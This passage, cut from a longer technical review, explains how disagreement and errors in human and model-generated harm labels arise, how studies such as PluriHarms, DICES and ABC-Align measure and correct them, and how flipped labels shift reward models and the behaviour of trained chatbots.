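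The evidence on harm comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. The two ratings a person gave to a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron and suppressing automatic shutdown.

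Three pairs is a very small sample, and one researcher decided that they were equivalent. In another pair, one prompt asks how a security researcher would reverse-engineer an app "without exploiting" its weaknesses, while the other asks for "detailed steps" and leaves out that condition. A labeller could reasonably rate these differently. Still, the person in the published example gave 93 to the more cautious request and 12 to the other, which is hard to defend. In four further pairs, where one prompt was clearly worse, 7.9% of comparisons favoured the wrong prompt by more than 15 points.

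The most striking claim is that removing inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Several details weaken it. The analysis removed half of the labellers, and it didn't measure inconsistency by asking anyone the same question twice. It grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the spread of a person's ratings within each theme with the spread in random groups of that person's ratings:

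inconsistency = variance within a theme / expected variance in a random group of the same size

On this measure, a labeller who gives every prompt about weapons a 90 looks more consistent than one who gives 90 to a request for bomb instructions and 10 to a question about the history of gunpowder, though the second is labelling better.

Each verdict came from repeated random draws of five labellers and depended mainly on how many of the five rated the prompt as harmful, rather than on whether the average rating was above or below 50. Compared with the full pool, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent half of labellers took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Together, these changes would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine both. If so, removing the less consistent half alone changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts.

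Consistent labellers are not necessarily more correct. The consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues describe the other half as biased towards permissiveness. But the consistent half could instead be too strict, and the data don't show which half is right. The researchers acknowledge that a person can apply an odd reading of the instructions with perfect consistency, and that nobody has tested whether filtering labellers by consistency produces better reward models.

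A developer therefore shouldn't discard labellers based on such a score. A better check is to give each person some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example of 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 cost. Comparing the labels with reference labels on clear-cut items would then show whether the consistent labellers are also right.

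### Mistakes, unclear rules and differing values

Two people can give the same response different labels because one misread the task, because the codebook allows both labels, or because they have different views of what is harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these causes because each needs a different remedy.

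| Cause | Example | Evidence to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A labeller judges the user's message when the task is to judge the response | The labeller changes the label after rereading the instructions, or gives another label to a repeated item | Training, better task design, and relabelling the affected items |
| Unclear rule | The codebook forbids offensive language but doesn't mention quoting it | Careful labellers justify opposite labels from the same sentence | Rewriting the rule and relabelling |
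| Differing values | Labellers who understand the rule disagree about whether a joke demeans anyone | The disagreement survives a clear rule and a second look | Deciding whose judgment the label should represent |

Unclear rules can look like differing values when two datasets are combined. *CourtGuard* (2026) checked part of BeaverTails against a single safety policy and found that most of the labels that changed did so because the rules differed. BeaverTails, like PKU-SafeRLHF, labels a dangerous question followed by a refusal as safe, whereas many moderation policies also consider the user's intent.

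Unclear rules and differing values can't always be separated as causes of disagreement. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, that responses should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making this principle precise means deciding what equality requires, and people with different politics will decide differently.

A simple way to find out why labellers disagree is to ask them. In Wang and colleagues' study of AI-generated images, labellers' comments revealed motives, such as disgust, that would not have been clear from the ratings alone. But labellers commented on only 16.8% of the items they rated, and a third never commented. Collecting explanations also costs money, and people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision.

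### Inferring each labeller's rules

Oesterling and colleagues propose working out a labeller's rules from the labels alone. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model and build it in three steps.

First, a language model picks out words and phrases that might matter for safety from an existing dataset, and software merges the near-duplicates into concepts ("bullets" and "gunpowder" become "ammunition"). This produced 483 concepts from BeaverTails. Next, software records which concepts are present in each text. These records are meant to be factual. They show whether a text mentions a weapon, for example, and the labeller decides whether that makes it harmful. Finally, a simple model for each labeller learns which concepts are associated with that person's "unsafe" labels.

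One version of the model gives each concept a weight:

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

Each x is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The weights can't be negative, so a concept can only make a text look more dangerous, and the starting value b makes "safe" the default. The other version learns rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and gives instructions, or if it contains a slur". Because each labeller's model uses the same concepts, a developer can list the rules that one labeller follows and another doesn't.

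The researchers tested the method on labels from language models before trying it on people. In one test, they told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules correctly showed the difference. With five ordinary models as labellers, the inferred rules predicted 71% to 83% of their labels on two datasets. That's respectable for such simple rules, but the either/or rules found only 47% to 78% of the texts that a given labeller had marked unsafe. A missing rule is therefore weak evidence that a factor doesn't affect a labeller's decisions.

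Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. The users were trying to provoke harmful replies, and the labellers had to judge only the chatbot's final response. Comparing each person's rules with rules inferred from safety experts' labels revealed three patterns:

- Some people marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, even when the chatbot responded safely. The researchers treat this as a misunderstanding of the task.
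- Some marked a response unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject. The experts accepted this as safe, but the instructions didn't settle whether a chatbot has to object to what the user said.
- Some objected when the chatbot asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, since this invites the user to continue. The instructions left this open too.

A majority vote would have treated all of these as the same kind of error, but the first pattern calls for better labeller training and the other two for a decision about the codebook. The method shows only which features go with a label, and the researchers decided which patterns were mistakes. A person who marks the whole conversation unsafe might have misread the instructions, or might believe that a chatbot should end such conversations, so someone still has to ask that person why.

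The researchers also compared demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature and asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this reply unsafe, while older labellers were more likely to accept it. In another, labellers with college degrees objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which less educated labellers judged safe. For most groups, the researchers found rules that picked out responses the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

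These are single conversations, chosen to illustrate differences, and Oesterling and colleagues warn against using them to predict what any individual thinks. As a remedy, they suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that the combined model catches whatever any group considers harmful. But the rules can only make a response look more dangerous, so this would not help a group that finds the majority too strict, perhaps because filters keep removing discussions of its own history.

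### Ways of combining divided labels

Training usually needs one target for each response, so a developer has to decide how to handle labels that still disagree after correcting mistakes and clarifying the rules. Developers usually take a majority vote, keep the proportion of labellers who chose each label, or model each labeller separately.

Suppose 100 people label two responses, and ten of them belong to a group that the first response mentions.

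| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group members who say "harmful" | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Others who say "harmful" | 9 of 90 | 16 of 90 |
| Majority vote | Safe | Safe |
| Proportion saying "harmful" | 18% | 18% |
| Expected votes for "harmful" on a jury of 8 group members and 4 others | About 8 of 12 | About 2 of 12 |

A majority vote labels both responses "safe". That's fine for Response 2, where the objections are scattered and may be careless errors, but for Response 1 it hides that nearly everyone in the group objects.

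**A label distribution** keeps the 18%. A classifier can learn to predict that proportion, and a developer can send divided cases to a person or make the chatbot more cautious about them. However, the distribution doesn't record who disagreed, so the two responses still look identical.

Averaging numerical ratings can also train a model on a standard that no labeller holds. When psychiatrist A scored a response 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C scored it 2, the average was 3. The rubric defines a 3 as a partial disclaimer with slightly too much direction, and neither psychiatrist had described the response that way.

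**Models of individual labellers** can distinguish the two responses. Gordon and colleagues introduced the best-known method, jury learning, in 2022. As Coyne describes it, a model learns to predict how each labeller in the dataset would judge an item. The developer then chooses which people or groups make up the jury, and in what proportions, and the system predicts the jury's verdict. In the example, a jury of mostly group members would mark Response 1 harmful and Response 2 safe.

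Jury learning makes the choice of whose labels count explicit, but somebody still has to make that choice. The method also requires a record of who gave each label, and enough labels from each person to learn from. If people contradict themselves as often as Ghafouri and colleagues suspect, some of what the model learns about an individual will be noise. Accuracy can also appear to fall when a system gives weight to minority labels, because no single verdict can match everyone's.

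Jafari and colleagues recommend averaging experts' ratings as usual for each factor where reliability is adequate. For the other factors, they recommend asking experts to declare their approach before they start rating, then keeping ratings from different approaches separate. A crisis line could train its model on the judgments of experts whose approach suits its callers. Choosing an approach is harder for a general chatbot, because there is no way to know whether the next user is idly curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

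### When a minority view should count

None of these methods determines whether the ten group members should prevail. Coyne argues that this depends on which of three roles the labellers have. They may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision binds the developer because of whom they represent. The table applies these roles to harm labels and lists the two kinds of evidence separately.

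| Role | Typical question | Suitable labellers | A minority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this break our policy? | People who can reproduce the developer's judgments | The developer may overrule it |
| Evidence about facts | Would these instructions work? | People with relevant knowledge | May be the only correct one |
| Evidence about a community | Would people find this demeaning? | A representative sample | Is part of the result and stays in the proportion |
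| Authority | Should a chatbot take sides on this political dispute? | A representative sample whose decision the developer accepts | Can lose a fair vote, unless the procedure protects it |

If labellers are there to apply the developer's judgment, the developer can properly overrule them. OpenAI described its InstructGPT project this way in 2022, writing that it was aligning the model to its researchers' own preferences. It preferred labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time. A dissenting label can still be useful, because it may reveal a case that the policy's writers forgot.

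On factual questions, what labellers know matters more than how many of them agree. If nine crowdworkers think a recipe for a poison is harmless nonsense and a chemist says it would work, the developer should listen to the chemist. Coyne extends this to people who know about a harm from experience. Members of a group may recognise a coded insult that others miss, so a varied set of labellers can be more useful than one that matches the proportions of the population.

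If labels are meant to measure what a community thinks, and 18% of its members find a joke demeaning, the label should record 18%, and rounding that down to zero is a measurement error. High agreement may only mean that the labellers are too alike.

Authority is the most demanding role. Coyne thinks labellers can have it only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to accept their decision. Ordinary crowdworkers don't qualify, because a company can instruct, correct and dismiss them. A company that says its chatbot reflects the public's values, but removes labellers who disagree with its staff, is taking credit for consulting the public when it hasn't. Coyne adds that this can make the company look less responsible for the resulting harm than it is.

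Many projects mix the roles without noticing. InstructGPT's labellers had to make responses "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves unclear whether they should apply OpenAI's policy, their own opinion or the public's. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why agreement is often low. He recommends dividing harm into separate questions and giving each its own labellers, instructions and method of combining labels. This costs more, and the developer must decide how much weight to give each answer in the final reward.

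The psychiatrists' task could be divided this way. Almost anyone with a codebook could label whether a response states that it comes from an AI. Psychiatrists have relevant knowledge on the factual question of whether a response makes suicide more likely, though one of the three remarked that psychiatrists predict suicide risk with only 54% accuracy. Whether every chatbot should have to remind a distressed person that it isn't a professional is a policy question. Patients and their families have as much claim to be heard on it as psychiatrists do, and averaging three experts' scores is a poor way to decide it.

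## Using a model to apply the labels and correcting its errors

Three psychiatrists can rate 360 responses, but training a reward model can take a hundred thousand labels or more. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) estimated that paying one crowdworker to label 1,000 social media posts would cost $130. GPT-4o mini cost nine cents. At those prices, developers will have a model apply most of the labels and will need to find out what mistakes it makes.

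### Repeated answers and shared mistakes

Labels from a model cost little, so they are easy to repeat. Wang and colleagues set each model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, to zero so that a second run would give much the same labels as the first. Matching runs show only stability, which Krippendorff ranks as the weakest evidence of reliability. A model that wrongly marks the advice on bribing an official as "safe" can make the same mistake on every run.

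Changing something that shouldn't affect the label, such as the wording of the prompt, is more informative. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a replication of 37 social science labelling tasks in which a few rewordings of the prompt were enough to make any result statistically significant. Labels that change with the wording can still help identify hard cases. Nakamura and colleagues found that most models were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt on texts that people also disagreed about.

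Agreement between different models is better evidence, but only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models each mislabel 10% of responses. If their mistakes are independent, all three agree on about 73% of responses, and a majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, they agree on every response, but the vote is wrong on 10%.

Models are likely to make the same mistakes because they pick up similar biases in training. According to Xu and colleagues, researchers have found that models used as labellers favour longer answers and whichever option comes first. Adding a fourth model with the same biases would not cancel them out.

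### How models compare with people

The most favourable recent evidence comes from Nakamura and colleagues. In addition to their codebook experiment, they had 13 models and the three doctoral students label 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks, such as spotting negative campaigning. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61. Each model's average alpha with the students was between 0.47 and 0.64, excluding one old, weak model. On the other seven tasks, the students' average alpha was 0.28, and the same models' averages with them were between 0.29 and 0.44. A separate group of 165 crowdworkers agreed with the students less than the models did.

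The same texts were also difficult for both models and people. On the more reliable tasks, the models matched the third student about 89% of the time when the other two students agreed about a text, but only 66% of the time when they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, so a mismatch with a human label isn't necessarily the model's mistake.

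That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the models are accurate, because they and the students could share a prejudice. The standard was also low, because the students had no training or pilot rounds and worked from codebooks that GPT-5.5 had helped to write from published articles.

Xu and colleagues try to separate errors caused by the task from errors caused by the model. Two people who didn't help make the reference labels do the same task as the model. If people miss the reference label on a share h of items and the model misses it on a share m, Xu and colleagues attribute h / (h + m) of the model's errors to the task. They calculate this separately for near misses and large ones. The formula is arbitrary, since it attributes half of a model's errors to the model even when the model is exactly as error-prone as people. But the extra test is worth running because it shows how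 much agreement with the reference labels a developer can reasonably expect. Xu and colleagues, who worked with educational data, warn that pushing a model past that level risks teaching it the noise and prejudices in the reference labels.

The election study by Wang and colleagues is closer to harm labelling. Six models labelled nearly 100,000 posts from X about the 2024 US election for hate speech, conspiracy theories and three other categories. Thirty-four crowdworkers labelled a random 1,000 of the posts, with three workers per post. The paper's summary reports a mean alpha of 0.70 among models and 0.62 among people, but both figures come from the best-agreeing sets of labellers in each category. For people, these were chosen from 193 sets, based on batches of only 25 posts. Such a batch might contain one or two hateful posts, so a few sets will agree very well by luck. The average alpha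 among people for hate speech was 0.18.

Cohen's kappa gives a fairer comparison. For hate speech, it averaged 0.62 between pairs of models and 0.32 between pairs of people. When Wang and colleagues compared each model with the workers' majority verdict, kappa was between 0.28 and 0.46. Combining models didn't help much here. Majority votes of three models averaged 0.43, slightly below GPT-4o on its own, and missed about 36% of the posts that most workers had called hate speech.

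So the models agreed with each other far more than with people. Shared bias would produce this pattern, but so would careless human labels, because noisy labels agree less with all others. With an alpha of 0.18 among the workers, it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. Workers further to the right politically were somewhat more likely to mark posts as hate speech, so the verdict also depended on the makeup of the group, which included 14 Democrats and three Republicans.

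Missing labels are a separate problem. One of Google's Gemini models returned no hate speech label for about 4% of the posts, and as in *Code as a Weapon*, the unlabeled items may be among the worst.

Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, studied the harmfulness of chatbot responses directly. Seventeen pairs of students ranked the responses of three small models to 984 prompts chosen to provoke harmful responses, and three large models from 2024 ranked the same responses. The researchers compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and, unlike alpha, isn't corrected for chance. The large models' rankings scored 0.70 to 0.79 against each other but only 0.53 to 0.60 against the students' rankings.

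Noise in the students' rankings could explain some of that gap too, so two of the researchers ranked the responses to 85 of the prompts. Their rankings overlapped more with the students' (0.66) than with the models' (0.44 to 0.57), which makes it less likely that the students were simply careless. But the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the students on those prompts as well as the researchers did (0.67). All three models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

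The direction of the errors matters more for training than the overall score. The large models in this study rated fewer responses as harmful than the students did. For one prompt asking how to rob someone, Llama 3.1 gave its worst rating to a response that only described the setting, rather than to one that explained how to approach the victim.

A model can agree closely with human raters and still err in one direction, which a measure of agreement alone may not reveal. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, used GPT-4.1 mini to score how far chatbots encouraged users' bad decisions or flattered their political views. The three researchers rated 150 of the responses without seeing the model's scores. Alpha between the model and the researchers was 0.786, close to the 0.807 among the researchers. Yet the model rated responses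 in both advice settings as less harmful on average than the researchers did. Eshuijs and colleagues sensibly use the model's scores to track changes during training, not to judge how safe a response is.

GPT-4o-mini's labels in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* also leaned towards "safe", but the classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* was too strict in places, marking spam and source code as severe harm. Each developer therefore has to measure whether its labelling model is too lenient or too strict on its own material.

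### Why half the flags can be wrong

Two figures describe a classifier's mistakes better than its overall accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe responses that it leaves alone. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it labels 1,000 responses of which 5% are harmful. On average, the results are:

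| | Harmful | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 45 | 47.5 | 92.5 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 902.5 | 907.5 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The classifier labels almost 95% of the responses correctly, but about half of its flags are wrong, because there are 19 safe responses for every harmful one. On a balanced test set, about 95% of its flags would be right.

The classifier also makes harm look more common than it is, since it flags 9.25% of responses. If p is the true prevalence and q is the share flagged, then

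q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

p = (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85 = 0.05

This recovers the true 5%, but only because the error rates are exactly right. If the specificity were really 93%, the same 9.25% would mean that only 2.7% of responses were harmful. Developers therefore shouldn't use error rates measured on other material.

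The formula also doesn't show which flags are wrong, and training needs a label for each response. When harm is rare, the simplest remedy is to have people check every response the classifier flags. In the example, they would read about 93 responses instead of 1,000 and could remove most of the false alarms, but the five harmful responses the classifier missed would still be labeled "safe".

### When the reference labels are wrong

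Developers measure sensitivity and specificity against reference labels, which also contain mistakes. If 10% of the reference labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will match only 90% of them, and a classifier that copies every mistake could match them all.

The distortion is much greater when harm is rare. Suppose the reference labels are wrong on a random 10% of the same 1,000 responses, of which 50 are harmful. The labels then correctly mark 45 of the harmful responses but also mark 95 safe ones as harmful, for a total of 140. A perfect classifier flags only the 50 harmful responses, which include 45 of those 140, so its sensitivity appears to be 32% instead of 100%.

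Some items have no settled label. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting prevalence as a range in such cases, by counting all the disputed items first as negative and then as positive. If 40 of 1,000 responses are clearly harmful and another 30 are disputed, the prevalence is between 4% and 7%. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure, but the range becomes useless if most items are disputed.

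### The Perspective study

The errors in these examples are random, meaning that they don't depend on anything in a response except whether it is harmful. Systematic errors, which vary with some other feature such as topic or dialect, do more damage. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan found such errors in Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Jigsaw.

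Researchers took 448,000 comments from news sites that people had already labelled, usually with up to ten labellers per comment, and treated the majority view as correct. In November 2022 they collected Perspective's labels for the same comments. Its accuracy was 92%, and its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are right, was 0.79 out of 1. Perspective was more likely to wrongly flag comments that disclosed a racial or ethnic identity, though the correlation between its errors and such disclosures was only 0.12.

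That was enough to create a false finding. TeBlunthuis and colleagues analysed how a comment's toxicity related to its number of likes and to whether it disclosed an identity. Likes had a small negative effect on toxicity when they used Perspective's labels, but no detectable effect when they used the human labels. In a second analysis, Perspective's labels obscured a link between likes and identity disclosure.

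An invented example shows how errors like this can remain after a correction. Suppose the classifier with 95% specificity labels the 1,000 comments, and 100 of them disclose an identity. In each group, 5% of comments are toxic. Specificity is 80% for comments that disclose an identity and about 97% for the rest, which still averages 95% across all the comments.

| | Disclose an identity | Don't disclose one |
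|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 5% | 5% |
| Flagged | 23.5% | 7.7% |
| Estimate after correcting with the average error rates | 21.8% | 3.1% |

The formula still gives the right total for all 1,000 comments, but it makes comments that disclose an identity look seven times as toxic as the others, even though the two groups are equally toxic. Only separate error rates for each group would reveal the mistake.

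Researchers rarely correct for a classifier's mistakes. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, published between 2013 and 2021, that used trained classifiers to label text. Of these, 85% reported how well the classifier performed, but only 19% mentioned that its mistakes might affect the results, and only one study corrected for them. Readers can tell from an F1 score of 0.79 that the classifier makes errors, but not whom those errors affect.

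Their own correction uses a random sample with human labels to estimate how the chance of a flag depends on the true label and on other features, such as identity disclosure. For each remaining comment, it then weights the two possibilities, toxic and not toxic, by how likely each is given the classifier's label.

The researchers tested this method and three others on simulated data, with classifiers that were only about 72% to 74% accurate. They varied whether the classifier measured a cause or an outcome, and whether its errors were random or systematic. Theirs was the only method that gave the right answer on average in all four situations. In one of them, ignoring the errors reversed the direction of the estimated effect. The method also worked on the Perspective data, using 10,000 human labels.

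To correct the model's errors, the analyst has to include the features that the errors depend on, which is impossible if nobody recorded them. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend labelling a sample by hand before building any classifier, because the sample alone may answer the question.

### Correcting with a random sample

A random sample also supports a simpler correction, which doesn't require a theory of the errors. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe a general version for training, and for prevalence it becomes

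estimate = reference rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the full set − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose a developer has 100,000 responses and carefully labels a random 1,000, marking 5.5% as harmful. The classifier flags 10.25% of the sample but only 9.25% of the full set, which suggests that the sample contains a slightly higher share of harmful responses. With λ = 1, the estimated share for the full set falls by the whole one-point difference, from 5.5% to 4.5%. With λ = 0.48, it falls to about 5.0%.

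λ affects only the estimate's precision, because the two flag rates are equal on average. The table below uses the error rates from the earlier example, where the true prevalence is 5%.

| Weight on the classifier (λ) | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 0 (reference labels only) | ±1.35 percentage points |
| 1 | ±1.40 percentage points |
| 0.48 (the best value) | ±1.04 percentage points |

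Giving the classifier full weight is slightly worse than ignoring it, because it raises so many false alarms. At the best weight, its 100,000 labels are as useful as about 700 extra reference labels. That helps, but much less than the classifier's accuracy of almost 95% might suggest. Frankel and colleagues cite a related proof that when one model judges another that is at least as accurate as the judge, no unbiased correction can cut the number of reference labels needed by more than half.

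The relabelled sample has to be random, or the developer has to know how likely each item was to be chosen. Relabelling only the flagged items would never uncover harmful items that the model missed. Relabelling only the items that models disagree about is a good way to improve a codebook, but it would leave out the mistakes that all the models share.

### ABC-Align

Frankel and colleagues apply this idea to the training of language models. Their method, ABC-Align, combines a small set of human preference labels with a large set from another model, which they call the teacher. Training works by calculating a gradient, the direction in which a batch of examples would adjust the model's internal numbers. ABC-Align calculates three gradients at each step:

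- H, from the human labels on a small batch
- T, from the teacher's labels on the same small batch
- U, from the teacher's labels on a large batch that has no human labels

It then combines them:

gradient = T + a × (H − T) + b × (U − T)

H − T measures the teacher's error on examples where a human label is available. U − T brings in the large batch. With a = 1, the result is free of the teacher's bias on average, and earlier methods always used that setting. The drawback is that a small batch gives a noisy measurement of the error, and no number of teacher labels can remove all of that noise. ABC-Align therefore lets a fall below 1. When there are far more teacher labels than human ones, the best value is

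a = B² / (B² + S/n)

B is the size of the teacher's bias, n is the number of human labels in the batch, and S measures the noise in each human label that the teacher's labels can't help remove. If B² and S/n are equal, a is 0.5, so half of the bias remains. With ten times as many human labels, a rises to 0.91. The method adjusts a and b during training because nobody knows B or S in advance.

The most relevant test used real teachers with consistent biases, such as favoring certain styles of response. Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model on about 80,000 preference pairs, keeping the human label for 5% of them and using a teacher's labels for the rest. The table shows how often the reward model matched human preferences on pairs it wasn't trained on.

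| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | Human and teacher labels pooled | Earlier correction (a = 1) | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best in every row, and pooling the labels without a correction made results clearly worse when the teacher was poor. Surprisingly, ABC-Align gained five points even from the teacher in the last row, which agreed with people no more often than random guessing would, and it did better with the 74% teacher than with the 82% one. The table has no margins of error, so chance may explain part of this. Some of the gain may also come from steadier training rather than from information about preferences in the teacher's labels.

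Most of the other tests on preference data simulated the teacher's errors by flipping labels at random, and random errors are easier to correct than systematic bias. With 20% of the labels flipped and human labels for 1% of the pairs, ABC-Align reached 77%, compared with 70% for the earlier correction. Another test used school mathematics, and none of the tests was about harm.

The method balances the teacher's overall bias against noise, so it can leave some bias in, which is a concern for harm labels. If the teacher wrongly marks one dialect as abusive, and that dialect appears in 1% of the prompts, the mistake may add so little to B that the method leaves much of it uncorrected. Frankel and colleagues also describe a variant whose bias shrinks towards zero as training continues. A developer who uses either version should still measure the teacher's errors separately for each group they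 might affect.

### Reference labels that measure the wrong thing

All of these corrections move the model's labels towards the reference labels, so they can't fix a fault in what the reference labels measure. If a codebook counts only rude or violent language as harmful, the reference labels will mark the polite advice on bribing an official as "safe". If a model flags the advice, the flag will look like a false alarm and the correction will remove it. Collecting ten times as many reference labels would make the developer more confident in the result without fixing the fault.

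The error rates would look fine throughout, so the team needs an expert to check the likely damage before it relies on those rates. If the expert picks out the bribery advice, the team has to change the codebook and relabel the reference sample before any correction is worth running.

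## How labelling errors change what training rewards

Even after correction, some harm labels will be wrong. The effect of these errors depends on how many there are and, even more, on whether they tend to be in the same direction. Basic probability is enough to trace how a wrong label affects the reward model and, through it, a chatbot's answers.

### From agreement to error rates

Suppose two labellers each get a share e of yes/no labels wrong, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

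agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If two labellers agree on 81% of items, each has an error rate e of about 11%. The majority label from three such labellers is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which happens on 3e²(1 − e) + e³ of the items, or about 3%.

The BeaverTails crowdworkers agreed about 82% of the time on whether an exchange was safe, so by this calculation a majority vote of three workers would have produced very good labels. But they agreed only 61% of the time on which of two responses was less harmful. That implies each worker was wrong on about 27% of pairs, and a majority vote of three would still be wrong on about 17.5%.

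The equation has a second solution, in which two labellers are each wrong 89% of the time and still agree on 81% of items. An error rate that high would be absurd for a whole dataset, but it is possible for a single topic where the codebook is wrong, such as polite advice on fraud.

The main weakness is the assumption that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every item. The same 81% agreement could arise in other ways:

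| Source of the disagreement | Each labeller's error rate | Error rate after a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes, equally likely on every item | 11% | 3% |
| Pure guessing on the hardest 38% of items, no mistakes elsewhere | 19% | 19% |
| The same mistake by everyone on 10% of items, independent mistakes elsewhere | 21% | 14% |

In the second row, adding labellers doesn't help, because a vote among people guessing at random is no more accurate than one person's guess. The formula also fails if one labeller is much more careful than the other, or if false alarms and missed harm occur at different rates. It is meaningless where people disagree because their values differ, since there is no correct label.

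### What flipped labels do to the score

The formula that reward models use to turn a gap between two scores into a probability is called the Bradley-Terry model. It also works in reverse: if one response wins a share p of comparisons, the gap that fits is

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fraction is the odds of winning, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose labellers who made no mistakes would choose the safer of two responses 90% of the time, with the other 10% reflecting real differences of opinion. The odds are then 9 to 1, and the gap is ln 9, or about 2.20.

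Now suppose a share ε of the labels are flipped, so that the wrong response is recorded as the winner. The safer response wins

q = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

If 20% of labels flip at random, the safer response wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons, and the gap falls to 1.05. At any flip rate below 50%, the gap shrinks but the reward model still scores the safer response higher.

Labelling errors can do more damage when they depend on a feature of the text. Suppose 60% of labels flip for prompts in one dialect, perhaps because labellers mistake its ordinary expressions for abuse. The safer response then wins only 42% of those comparisons, and the gap becomes −0.32, so the reward model scores the more harmful response higher for that dialect.

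A developer could easily overlook this. If the dialect makes up 5% of the pairs and 5% of all other labels flip, the flip rate for the whole dataset is under 8%. Measuring agreement within the dialect might not reveal the problem either. If every label there flipped, labellers would prefer the safer response in 10% of comparisons, and two labellers would agree 82% of the time, the same as with no flips.

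### From the score to the model's behaviour

How far a gap in scores changes the model's behaviour depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the quantity to maximise is

average score − λ × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The penalty weight λ sets how much that distance costs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, give the ideal solution, in which each response's new probability is proportional to

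starting probability × e^(score / λ)

Training therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by e^(gap / λ). The table applies this to the running example.

| | No flips | 20% flipped at random | 60% flipped in one dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer response wins | 90% | 74% | 42% |
| Learned gap | 2.20 | 1.05 | −0.32 |
| Odds of safer response multiplied by, at λ = 1 | 9 | 2.8 | 0.72 |
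| At λ = 0.5 | 81 | 8.1 | 0.52 |
| At λ = 0.25 | 6,561 | 66 | 0.27 |

If the two responses start out equally likely, a penalty weight of 1 gives the trained model the same preferences as the labels, so it chooses the safer response 90%, 74% or 42% of the time. A lower weight exaggerates those preferences. If noisy labels have made training too weak, a developer could lower the weight from 0.5 to 0.25, which would raise the odds in the middle column from 8.1 to 66. But this would also make the dialect problem worse, cutting the multiplier there from 0.52 to 0.27.

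The table shows where training would end up under ideal conditions. Real training stops earlier, and a reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so the table is more reliable for the direction of the change than for its size.

### More labels and shared mistakes

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors, which tend to cancel out. With 11 independent labels on comparisons like the one in the middle column, the majority would favour the safer response 96% of the time. With 101 labels, the majority would almost certainly favour it.

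In the dialect, more labels have the opposite effect, making the reward model more likely to learn the wrong answer. With 11 labels, there is a 29% chance that most will happen to favour the safer response. That chance falls to about 5% with 101 labels and to below one in a million with 1,001.

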